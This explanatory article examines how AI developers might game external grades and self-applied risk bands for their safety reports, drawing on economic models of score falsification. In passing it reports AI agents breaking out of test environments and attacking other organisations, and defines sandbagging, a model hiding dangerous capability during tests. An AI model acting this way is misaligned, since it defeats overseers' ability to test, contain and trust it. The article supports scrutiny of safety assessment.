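# How AI developers can game the scores given to their safety reports

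## How AI safety reports are scored, and what depends on the result

AI safety reports describe the dangers of a developer's AI models and what the developer does about them. Other people judge the developer by these reports. Nonprofits grade them, laws in Europe and several US states require them, and developers use the test results in them to decide whether a model needs extra safeguards. A developer that wants a better result can make its models safer, but it can also reword a policy or choose a more favorable test without reducing the danger.

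### Frameworks and system cards

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, or escaping human control. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its own a Preparedness Framework. Twelve companies published frameworks after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

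The core of a good framework is a set of if-then pairs. For example, a framework might say that if a model can talk a novice through a hard step in making a pathogen, the company's filters must stop nearly every attempt to get that help. The company therefore has to measure how dangerous the model is for the "if" and how well its safeguards work for the "then". Stelling and colleagues argue that if the safeguards fall short, the framework should commit the company to pausing development or release until they are good enough. They also want each pair to be based on a stated risk tolerance, meaning the probability and severity of harm the company will accept. None of the twelve companies got even a quarter of the available marks for defining one.

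A system card, or model card, covers only a single model and usually comes out with it. It reports which dangers the developer tested for, how the model did and what safeguards the developer added. It therefore contains much of the evidence on whether the developer kept the promises in its framework, and the developer writes both documents.

AI safety reports are judged against outsiders' grading criteria, risk bands that developers define and apply to themselves, and legal duties.

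### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the broadest of the outside grades, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Summer 2026 edition, published in July, covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI; the Chinese developers Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai; and France's Mistral. The institute chose them mainly for the capability of their models, but also considered regional spread.

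It judges each company on 37 indicators. These include whether the company tests its models for dangerous capabilities, how good its whistleblowing policy is, and how its main model does on a safety benchmark from Stanford University. The indicators fall into six domains: Risk Assessment (6 indicators), Current Harms (9), Safety Frameworks (4), Existential Safety (4), Governance and Accountability (4) and Information Sharing (10).

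The institute's staff then collect evidence. For this edition, they collected public material up to 3 June 2026. In April, they also emailed every company a 35-question survey about things that companies tend not to publish, such as who tests their models before release and whether the company pays those testers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Answering the survey is one of the ten Information Sharing indicators. The staff sorted all the evidence into grading sheets by company and indicator. They preferred companies' own documents to second-hand accounts where they could, and used investigative journalism for practices that companies had not disclosed.

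Seven outside experts graded the companies, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford. Each expert graded every company from A+ to F, against absolute standards, in the domains that fitted their expertise. The institute set no fixed weights within a domain, so one reviewer could treat outside testing as decisive for Risk Assessment while another gave more weight to trials with human subjects. Individual reviewers' grades stay confidential.

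The institute converts the letter grades to numbers on the scale that American universities use, from 4.3 for an A+ and 4.0 for an A down to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, and then averages the six domain scores into one overall score. A full letter gained in one domain therefore raises the overall score by a sixth of a point, about 0.17. Indicators also tend to count for more in domains that have fewer of them. If a reviewer weighed all the indicators in a domain equally, each of the four under Governance and Accountability would make up a twenty-fourth of the overall score, and each of the ten under Information Sharing would make up a sixtieth.

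| Company | Score | Grade, Summer 2026 | Grade, Winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not graded |

One sentence in the index's text lists OpenAI's grade as a C+, but the results tables list it as a C, with a score just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+. The weakest domain was Existential Safety, which covers plans for controlling systems at least as capable as people. In the results table, no company scored above a D+ in that domain, and six of the nine failed.

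The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it "cannot independently verify individual company claims" and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which is the main weakness of its grades. It also has trouble telling a company with poor practices from one that merely discloses little, since companies control most of what outsiders see. This weakness affects some domains more than others. Much of Current Harms rests on benchmarks that outside bodies maintain and on publicly reported incidents, which a better-written document does little to change. Safety Frameworks is the most affected because reviewers grade the documents themselves.

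Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports Mistral's complaint that the index penalises developers who, like Mistral, let anyone download their models and build in their own controls. It also points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share that worry. Neither point makes the grades wrong, but people who disagree about what a grade should measure will also disagree about whether a company has gamed it.

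The nonprofit SaferAI, whose researchers wrote the study of twelve frameworks, takes a narrower and more mechanical approach. Its rubric has 65 criteria, each with a scale and a weight, in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. The researchers took the criteria from risk management in industries like aviation and nuclear power. They read only the framework, mark each criterion from 0 to 100% and publish their reasoning for every mark; the best overall score was 34%. Unlike the institute's reviewers, they also publish the weights, so a developer can work out in advance how much a given sentence in its framework would add to its score. Stelling and colleagues say they assess whether a commitment is present, not whether it is good. A company could therefore set a danger threshold far too high and still score well for having one.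 The two assessments are not fully independent, because the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for the Safety Frameworks domain, though the institute's own reviewers do the scoring.

### Bands that developers apply to themselves

A band is a range of scores or capabilities that a rule treats alike, and a threshold is the point where one band ends and the next begins. Letter grades are bands, and so are the risk levels in safety frameworks, such as "High" or "Critical". Risk levels have more direct consequences, because when a model reaches a higher band, the company is supposed to apply stronger safeguards before proceeding with it.

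In the summer of 2026, OpenAI said that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for carrying out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. It paused some internal work on Astra until it could put stronger security controls in place (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI also said that its tighter security for training and testing models had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". If that is right, it is evidence that developers sometimes let their own risk thresholds restrict their work.

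The company sets the threshold, designs or commissions the test, interprets the result and decides what follows, and it may rewrite the threshold later. The rules are often worded loosely enough to leave it discretion at each step. Stelling and colleagues found thresholds that depend on words like "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition attached. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute made a similar criticism and added that OpenAI's leadership can override its internal Safety Advisory Group. They also found that almost no company gets a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations.

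### The law as of December 2026

The laws in force mostly require developers to write certain documents, follow them and be truthful in them, and none of these laws assigns a grade.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce what it calls systemic risks, and to notify the European Commission when they know they are developing such a model. Most of these providers have chosen to show compliance by signing a Code of Practice. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, signing is optional, but companies that don't sign must show compliance in another way. Signatories regularly review their safety frameworks and send the Commission's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before putting a model on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

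For the first year the Commission could do little to enforce any of this. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that people familiar with the matter expect the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, after their AI agents got out of test environments and attacked other organisations. The Commission has publicly confirmed only that it has requested information and is assessing the replies.

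California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework and review it every year, and before releasing each new model they must publish a report that includes the results of their safety assessments. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in danger. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties for missing documents and for materially false statements about compliance, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence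 Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

SB 53 also exposes a developer to fines for breaking its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what would legally count as a breach. SaferAI gives higher marks for "we will" than for "we may consider", but a lawyer worried about penalties would presumably recommend the vaguer wording. A vague framework could therefore reflect evasion or ordinary legal caution, and the two look alike from the outside.

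New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same computing power and revenue thresholds as California's law. It is stricter on incidents, which developers must disclose within 72 hours, and it gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers must also register with that department. The state has already opened a registration portal, and on 17 November 2026 its Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has enacted a similar law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with New York's and California's.

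At the federal level there is only a promise, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. It describes four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. It carries no penalties, puts no agency in charge, and does not specify what an auditor must test or who the auditors will be, according to the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*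 (2026). The companies therefore have a few weeks to choose their own auditors.

### What a developer stands to gain or lose

The firmest consequences are those set by law. A false statement in a safety report can bring a penalty in California. A good audit may soon reduce a developer's liability for harm under two state laws from September 2026, although they do not require one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

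Scores can also affect a developer's freedom to release a model, which is probably the largest stake in a fast-moving market. As the Astra pause shows, a result in the wrong band can lead a developer to hold up its own work. Governments can also intervene. The Future of Life Institute recounts that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 within days of release. No safety grade triggered that order, but it gives developers a reason to care how dangerous their models look on paper.

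The effects of scores on reputation are harder to establish. Stelling and colleagues base part of their case for scoring frameworks on research suggesting that developers often respond to public evaluation, especially where their standing affects whom they can hire and how regulators treat them. They expect the scores to help investors judge risk, as well as business customers, who may inherit legal liability when they build an AI model into a product. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies, and that more than half of them now answer it, when at first almost none showed interest. Tegmark is not a neutral source, since the survey is his own institute's, and a company may answer it to improve its grade rather than because it cares about safety. Stelling and colleagues see the same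 risk in their own work, since public assessment may lead companies to make strong commitments mainly for the sake of their reputation.

### What counts as gaming

Gaming is any action that improves a score or a band without improving what the assessor means to measure. The general worry is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

Suppose a developer tests how much a model can help with biological weapons, and the result falls just inside the "High" band. The developer could remove dangerous material from the training data, retrain the model and test it again. If the result is lower because the model now contains less knowledge about pathogens, that is a real improvement rather than gaming, even if the developer only wanted to get below the "High" band.

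A developer could instead leave the model unchanged and repeat the test with fewer attempts per question because it expects a lower result. The band would change even though the model was just as dangerous as before. This is gaming, though it may be legal.

A different team might have used too few attempts from the start because it did not know how much the number mattered. The published result would be just as misleading, but the error would be honest, since nobody chose the method for its effect on the score. Honest errors should make models look too dangerous about as often as too safe, unless the method itself is biased, whereas gaming only makes them look safer. An outsider can seldom tell from one result whether it reflects an honest error or gaming, but might be able to tell from a series of results.

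Lawful compliance is the hardest to distinguish from gaming. A developer that publishes a framework because SB 53 requires one has complied, and if the framework does nothing for safety, the fault may lie with the law. A developer is gaming when the rule leaves it a choice and it picks an option for its effect on the result, knowing that the option does nothing for safety. Whether a higher score is misleading also depends on what the score is taken to measure. Suppose a company has run a sound internal audit for years and now adds a paragraph about it to its framework, which raises its SaferAI score. The score is now a more accurate measure of what the company has publicly committed to, but someone who reads it as a measure of how safe the company is will wrongly conclude that the company has become safer.

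An assessor's scoring rule for safety reports is the procedure that leads from evidence to a grade or band. Statisticians use the same term for a formula that grades probability forecasts, such as the Brier score for weather predictions. Gaming, as used here, is something an organisation does. A separate problem is that a model might behave differently when it detects a test, for example by hiding a dangerous capability, which researchers call sandbagging. That would also spoil a safety report, but it can happen even when the developer is trying hard to get an accurate result.

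### Alleged, consistent, demonstrated

Accusations of gaming are common but rarely proven, so it helps to grade the evidence. A response is *alleged* when a critic, a rival or a former employee says that a developer acted for the sake of the score, and little else supports the charge. It is *consistent with gaming* when the documented facts fit both gaming and an innocent explanation. It is *demonstrated* when the evidence leaves no reasonable innocent explanation. An internal memo or an admission could be enough. So could a statistical pattern across many organisations, such as a cluster of results just on the favourable side of a threshold, if honest measurement would not produce it.

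With AI developers, that last route is mostly unavailable for now, because there are few of them and each publishes few results. Their motives are also often mixed. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. Weeks before the request, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the stricter rules would raise costs for OpenAI's smaller competitors, but also that the protections may well be necessary.

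## When it pays to change a score: the basic model

Outsiders can rarely prove why a developer did something, but they can often work out whether it would have gained from gaming its score. The economics paper *Falsification-proof non-market allocation mechanisms* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2026) models the choice to game a score when institutions allocate goods by score instead of price, as with school places, public housing and green labels. A safety grade or a risk band can work similarly.

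### Natural scores and presented scores

In the model, every party has a natural score, s, which it would get if it did nothing to influence the measurement. It can instead present a different score, t, and c(t|s) is the cost of presenting t when the natural score is s. Presenting the natural score has no cost. The cost of presenting a different one can include staff time, the discomfort of lying and the expected penalty for getting caught.

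Perez-Richet and Skreta use "falsification" to mean any activity that costs the party something, wastes resources and alters the score. This includes teaching to the test as well as forgery, so a developer can falsify in this sense without breaking any law.

The prize is worth 1 to every party, so a cost of 0.3 means 30% of the value of the prize. The assessor announces a rule, a(t), which gives the chance that a party presenting the score t gets the prize. Moving from s to t raises that chance by a(t) − a(s), and a party gains from falsifying when

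a(t) − a(s) > c(t|s).

For example, if a better score would raise a party's chance of winning the prize from 0.2 to 0.7, the party will spend up to half the prize's value to get that score.

The assessor cares about a party's worth, which is how much good it does to give that party the prize. If the prize is permission to release a model, worth might be the benefit of the release minus the expected harm, so a dangerous model would have negative worth. Worth rises with the natural score on average, which is why the assessor uses scores. Falsification changes the score but not the party's worth. The assessor's surplus is the total worth of the parties that get prizes.

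### A pass mark at zero

Suppose that natural scores are spread evenly from −1 to 1 and that each party's worth equals its natural score. The assessor wants to reward every party with a positive worth and no others, so it gives the prize to every party that presents a score of 0 or above. Falsifying a score costs as much as the distance moved, so going from −0.3 to 0 costs 0.3. To keep the sums simple, we count the whole population as 1.

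If everyone is honest, the top half of the parties get prizes. Their average worth is 0.5, so the surplus is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

But a party at −0.3 can raise its score to 0 at a cost of 0.3, win a prize worth 1, and come out 0.7 ahead. Even a party at −0.99 gains 0.01. Every party below 0 therefore raises its score to exactly 0, because a higher score would cost more and bring nothing extra. Now every party gets a prize. The lower half has an average worth of −0.5, so giving it prizes lowers the surplus by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, to 0. The assessor would have done just as well by giving everyone a prize without looking at any scores.

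The falsifiers make up half the population and moved an average distance of 0.5, so they spent 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on falsification. They received prizes worth 0.5 in total, so as a group they are 0.25 better off.

Half the population now has a presented score of exactly 0, and nobody has a lower one. This is an extreme case of bunching, an unusual pile-up of results just on the favourable side of a threshold. The parties at 0 seem to only just deserve the prize, but their average natural score is −0.5.

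The harm depends on the cost of falsification. If it costs twice the distance moved, only parties between −0.5 and 0 falsify. They are a quarter of the population with an average worth of −0.25, so the surplus falls by about 0.06, to 0.19. They spend 0.125 on falsification. Doubling the cost prevents three quarters of the damage to the assessor but only half of the waste, because each step costs the remaining falsifiers more. If falsification instead costs half the distance, everyone below 0 still does it and the surplus is still 0, but the waste is also 0.125. Waste is therefore greatest at the original cost, which is the highest at which everyone below 0 falsifies.

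As costs rise, the parties just below the pass mark keep falsifying because they have the shortest distance to go and their reward is as large as anyone's. These short moves are so profitable because the reward jumps at 0, and Perez-Richet and Skreta look for rules that make it climb more gradually.

The example leaves out some of the harm, because it has enough prizes that nobody with a high natural score loses one. Where places are limited, as in schools, a falsifier can take one from an honest applicant. Falsification can also damage trust in the system. Perez-Richet and Skreta cite a scandal in Germany, where transplant providers had manipulated the system for allocating livers, and organ donation then fell by 20% to 40%.

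### Increasing and decreasing returns

The example assumed that each step up costs the same. In practice the first step may be the cheapest or the most expensive.

Falsification has decreasing returns when each further step takes more effort than the last. Perez-Richet and Skreta give the example of memorising answers to increasingly hard test problems. Fines can have the same effect. If a bigger exaggeration is both more likely to be caught and more heavily fined, the expected penalty grows faster than the exaggeration.

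With increasing returns, each further step takes fewer resources. The paper's example is software for cheating on emissions tests, which is expensive to develop but cheap to use more widely. An AI developer might face both decreasing and increasing returns. It would make the easiest edits to its safety policy first, so later ones would take more work. But if it had a testing procedure that understates danger, it could reuse that procedure on each new model.

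The difference matters most when the reward rises steadily with the score. Suppose that each additional point on the score raises the chance of the prize by 0.5. If the cost of falsification is the square of the distance moved, a party does best to move up by 0.25, which gains it 0.125 and costs about 0.06. Every party that has room to move up will do this, whatever its natural score. If the cost is the square root of the distance, the same move costs 0.5 and isn't worth making. A move of a whole point isn't worth making either, because it costs 1 and gains 0.5.

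So decreasing returns encourage many small exaggerations, while increasing returns discourage them but can make a large one worthwhile if the reward jumps by enough. With the pass mark in the earlier example, parties below 0 would falsify under either cost function, but they would waste twice as much under the square root (about 0.33) as under the square (about 0.17).

### Why unequal gaming ability does the most damage

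Gaming ability is how easily a party can raise its score by falsification. It depends on skill, resources and scruples. *Score-based mechanisms* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2024) lets gaming ability vary with a party's discomfort at lying. A developer that hates to exaggerate therefore has low gaming ability, even if its writers are skilled.

If everyone has the same gaming ability and the reward rises steadily with the score, gaming need not mislead anyone. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2024) shows that every party then inflates its score by the same amount, which the assessor can subtract. If all developers add 0.2, a developer that presents 0.7 has a natural score of 0.5.

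This is still wasteful, because every developer spends resources inflating its score and none gains an advantage. But no developer can afford to stop alone, because the assessor would subtract 0.2 from an honest score too.

Unequal gaming ability is worse because the assessor no longer knows how much to subtract. Suppose one developer adds nothing to its score and another adds 0.4. The average inflation is still 0.2, but a presented score of 0.5 could come from an honest developer with a true score of 0.5 or a gamer with a true score of 0.1. Subtracting the average gives both a score of 0.3, which is too low for the honest developer and too high for the gamer.

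Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, show that this problem grows with the stakes. As the reward for a high score increases, scores reveal more about the parties' gaming ability and less about what they would have done without the incentive. Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, use a simple version in which

presented score = natural score + m × β × gaming ability.

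Here β is how strongly the reward depends on the score, and m is how easy the score is to manipulate. Suppose m is 1, and natural scores and gaming ability are unrelated and vary by the same amount. Differences in natural score then account for 80% of the variation in presented scores when β is 0.5, 50% when β is 1, and 20% when β is 2. If everyone had the same gaming ability, the figure would be 100% at any β.

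A score can therefore become less accurate when more people start to use it. Frankel and Kartik point out that showing a party's behaviour to additional observers can leave the existing observers less well informed. For example, a safety grade that only researchers read might be fairly accurate, but become less informative to those researchers once investors and regulators also act on it.

However, a pass mark can fail even when all parties are equally able to game it. In the earlier example, every party faced the same cost per step, and the assessor still lost all its surplus. The parties moved different distances to reach the same score, so the assessor couldn't correct the scores by subtracting the same amount from each. A ceiling on the scale has a similar effect, because parties near the top can't inflate their scores as much as the rest.

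Evidence from Brazil suggests that gaming ability can also be worth knowing about. *Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2024) studies the ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. The exam began as a measure of school quality, so students had little at stake. Federal universities adopted it for admissions at different times between 2009 and 2017, which let the researchers compare similar students who took the same exam with low or high stakes. High stakes widened the gap in average scores between private and public school students by about 10%, which fits the idea that richer students bought more test preparation. But high stakes also made the scores better predictors of who would stay in college and graduate, raising the correlations by about 10% to 30%.

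Private school students improved across a wide range of skills, and they tended to improve most on those that best predicted success in college. Much of their preparation was apparently just learning. The exam result therefore suggests that some of what looks like gaming is real effort, but it is weak evidence that polishing a safety report reflects well on a developer. Frankel and Kartik's model leaves out such effort because it treats all manipulation as useless.

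### Tasks that count and tasks that don't

Real effort can also cause trouble if the score draws it away from something more useful. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in order to drill the basic skills on the test. Drilling is real work that improves students' basic skills, so it isn't falsification. In 1989, by contrast, a teacher in South Carolina gave students the answers to a statewide test.

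Holmstrom and Milgrom ask how strongly an employer should reward a task it can measure when the worker also has a task it can't measure. Leaving aside the worker's dislike of risk, the best reward per unit of measured effort is

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. The fraction, which comes from the worker's costs, is the amount of unmeasured effort the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured effort.

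Say that an hour on either task is worth 1. If an extra hour of drilling takes no time from the other teaching, the reward should be 1. If it takes half an hour, the reward should be 0.5, and if it takes a full hour, the school shouldn't reward test results at all. When work on one task makes the other easier, an extra hour of drilling can instead add time to the other teaching, and then the reward should be more than 1.

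They get a starker result for a builder who renovates a home. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful, and a careless job is worthless even if it's punctual. The best contract then has no bonus for punctuality, because a bonus would lead the builder to spend all their time on speed. This assumes, as economists often don't, that people will do some work without a bonus and are willing to divide it sensibly. Similarly, a safety score is most likely to do harm at a developer that was already taking good care of things the score doesn't cover.

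### Four ways to raise a safety score from 5 to 8

An imaginary developer has ten safety staff. Five of them test models before release, and the other five monitor the models that the company uses internally. The assessor can observe the testing but not the monitoring. Each tester adds 1 point to the developer's score, while a person who only improved the wording of the safety report would add 3. Actual safety is the number of testers multiplied by the number of monitors, since each kind of work is of little use without the other.

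| What the developer does | Testers | Monitors | Writers | Score | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| Hires three testers | 8 | 5 | 0 | 8 | 40 |
| Moves three monitors to testing, and their new tools double what each remaining monitor can do | 8 | 2 (working as 4) | 0 | 8 | 32 |
| Moves one monitor to writing | 5 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Moves three monitors to testing, with no new tools | 8 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 16 |

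The assessor sees a score of 8 in each of the last four rows. Safety improves if the score persuades the developer to spend more on safety overall, or if the measured work helps the unmeasured work enough to make up for the people it takes from it. Otherwise, safety gets worse.

In this example, moving three people to real testing reduces safety more than moving one person to polishing the report. This result depends on multiplying the two numbers. If they were added, moving three people to testing would leave safety at 10, while moving one to writing would reduce it to 9. The harm from neglecting the unmeasured task therefore depends on how badly the developer needs both tasks.

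If several developers are scored on the same measure, they could all neglect the same things. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) models AI companies that adjust their investments to how a leaderboard compares their LLMs. A common benchmark can lead competitors to invest in the same capabilities. The paper is about capability rather than safety, but a widely used safety rubric could plausibly lead developers to spend their safety budgets on the same things.

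### When a score can bring about real effort

The developer in the table can get 3 points from a writer and only 1 from a tester, so if it cares only about its score, it will choose the writer. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) shows when an assessor can prevent this by changing how it combines the evidence.

Their main example is a student with a fixed amount of effort, whose grade depends on a test and on homework. An hour of cheating on the test adds 3 points to the test score, and an hour of copying homework adds 3 points to the homework score. An hour of studying adds only 2 points to each score, but it raises both. On either score alone, an hour of dishonesty therefore adds more points than an hour of studying.

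Suppose scores rise in proportion to effort. If the teacher counts only the test, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the grade and an hour of studying adds 2, so the student cheats. If the test and the homework each count for half, an hour of cheating on the test or copying homework adds 1.5 points and an hour of studying still adds 2, so the student studies. The student still studies if the test's weight is anywhere between one third and two thirds. The teacher doesn't have to catch anyone, because studying raises both scores while cheating or copying raises only one.

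This stops working when cheating is too easy. To match an hour of studying, the student needs 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in total. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, the student would need only 24 minutes of each, or 48 minutes in total. The student could get the same two scores with 12 minutes to spare, so no choice of weights would give the student a reason to study.

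More elaborate grading wouldn't help either. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any rule can bring about the desired effort without penalising better results, a simple weighted sum can too. They assume that the assessor knows how much each kind of effort adds to each result, and that the student keeps pushing for a higher grade. When there is only a pass mark, a party may stop once it is fairly sure of passing. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) models the problem this way and also allows for parties that don't fully understand the rule.

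The same reasoning gives a rough test for a safety rubric. Suppose a real safety practice raises the scores on several criteria equally, and a developer could instead raise the score on any one of them by writing. If writing for one criterion takes a tenth of the effort of the practice, the practice has to raise at least ten criteria at once before any set of weights can make it the better way to earn marks. If writing takes a hundredth of the effort, even a practice that raised all 65 of SaferAI's criteria would be the worse way to earn marks. A developer might still adopt the practice because it wants to be safe, but the score would give it no reason to.

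## Writing documents to fit the rubric

A developer can raise its SaferAI score just by rewriting its safety framework. The weights that Stelling and colleagues publish show roughly how much each new paragraph would add to the score.

### How text earns points

SaferAI's researchers score each criterion 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A framework gets 0% if it doesn't mention the subject, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for a partial treatment with few details, and 50% for a structured approach with important gaps. From 75% up, the scale refers to how thorough the company's "implementation" appears, although the researchers see only the company's description of it.

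Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best provision that any of the twelve companies had published on each criterion.

To see what a single paragraph is worth, take the criterion on external auditors. It makes up half of the audit criteria, which make up 20% of the governance group, which is a quarter of the total. Its share of the overall score is therefore

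0.5 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.025, or 2.5 points out of 100.

Google DeepMind got 10% on this criterion because its framework mentions outside expertise without committing to an audit. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, got 90% for promising annual external audits of its compliance and saying it will seek outside advice on its assessments. If Google DeepMind copied G42's wording and got the same mark, it would gain 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 points, raising its overall score from 20% to about 22%, above Meta's 21%.

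Google DeepMind would get the same 2 points whether it already held such audits, started them because of the new paragraph, or never held one. It would also get them if it hired an auditor too inexperienced or too friendly to find anything.

Some paragraphs are worth much more than others:

| What the framework should contain | Points available | Best mark so far |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for leaving out certain risks | 5.0 | 50% |
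| A commitment to pause if safeguards fall short | 3.3 | 50% |
| External auditors | 2.5 | 90% |
| Reasons to think that testers try as hard as real attackers would | 1.5 | 90% |
| A strong "tone from the top" about risk | 0.8 | 50% |
| A promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | 0.2 | 0% |

Five companies scored zero on the criterion for explaining why they leave out certain risks. Each could gain 2.5 points with an explanation as good as OpenAI's. This wouldn't necessarily be gaming, since the criterion is about the explanation itself, and a company writing one may notice a risk that it should have included.

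The bottom two rows are harder to defend. xAI got half marks for tone, partly for stating that it "seriously considers safety and security while developing and advancing AI models". That mark was worth about 0.4 points, twice what any company could earn by letting outside evaluators publish whatever they find. No company has promised to allow this, and keeping such a promise could be damaging. A developer that cared only about its score would write a statement like xAI's before making that promise.

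Developers can also be fined for false promises under SB 53, up to $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer with the heaviest duties under the law, so the fine alone may not deter much. Being caught breaking a published promise could hurt a developer more by damaging its reputation.

### Empty promises and unpublished practice

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they take frameworks at face value. They give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card despite having committed to share its test results. They also don't judge the quality of a commitment, so a company can earn many of the almost 5 points available for capability thresholds even if it sets them far too high.

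Scores can also err in the opposite direction, because good work earns nothing if the framework leaves it out. In 2022 Anthropic published research on open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for dangers that nobody has listed in advance. Anthropic's framework doesn't commit to the practice, and it scored 0% for identifying unknown risks. Stelling and colleagues defend the score by arguing that the research may have been an experiment that Anthropic later dropped. That seems fair if the score measures commitments, but it makes the score a poor guide to what Anthropic's testers do.

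A Google DeepMind spokesperson made a similar complaint about the 2025 ratings, telling TIME that they didn't take into account all of the company's safety efforts. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, partly agreed, saying that Google had done some good safety research but made few solid commitments. Google DeepMind scored 20% and Meta 5% on AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers more than frameworks, while SaferAI rated Meta slightly above Google DeepMind.

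SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, covered all public documents, including system cards and research papers. SaferAI later narrowed the scope, partly because companies that publish more would have an advantage, and partly because a research paper records what a company did once, while a framework is a continuing commitment. The narrower scope makes the comparison fairer but gives raters fewer facts to check a well-written framework against.

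### G42 and its assessor

G42 came third of the twelve with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind, and second in governance with 38%. In two footnotes, Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI contributed to writing G42's framework.

SaferAI advised G42 and then scored it, which is an obvious conflict of interest but isn't evidence that it marked G42 generously. An organisation that believes in external audits and risk committees will recommend them to a company it advises, then give the company credit for them under its own rubric. G42 would therefore score well even if every mark were honest. SaferAI also gave G42's framework 0% for both naming the people responsible for each risk and oversight by the board, and G42's total was well below those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

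The case makes it plausible that knowing what an assessor looks for helps a company score well. The evidence would be stronger if SaferAI had also scored a version of the framework from before it got involved. The scores don't measure whether G42 is safer than Google DeepMind, and the *AI Safety Index* doesn't cover G42, so there is no broader grade to compare with this one. Sceptics can use the published quotes and reasoning to check the marks, but not to check whether G42 does what its framework promises.

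Stelling and colleagues offer another possible reason some smaller companies do well. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best mark went to a company outside the five they consider the leading developers. These companies may have good ideas that the leaders should copy. They may also find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. A company can easily promise to lock down a very dangerous model if it doesn't expect to build one soon.

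### Did the ratings change anything?

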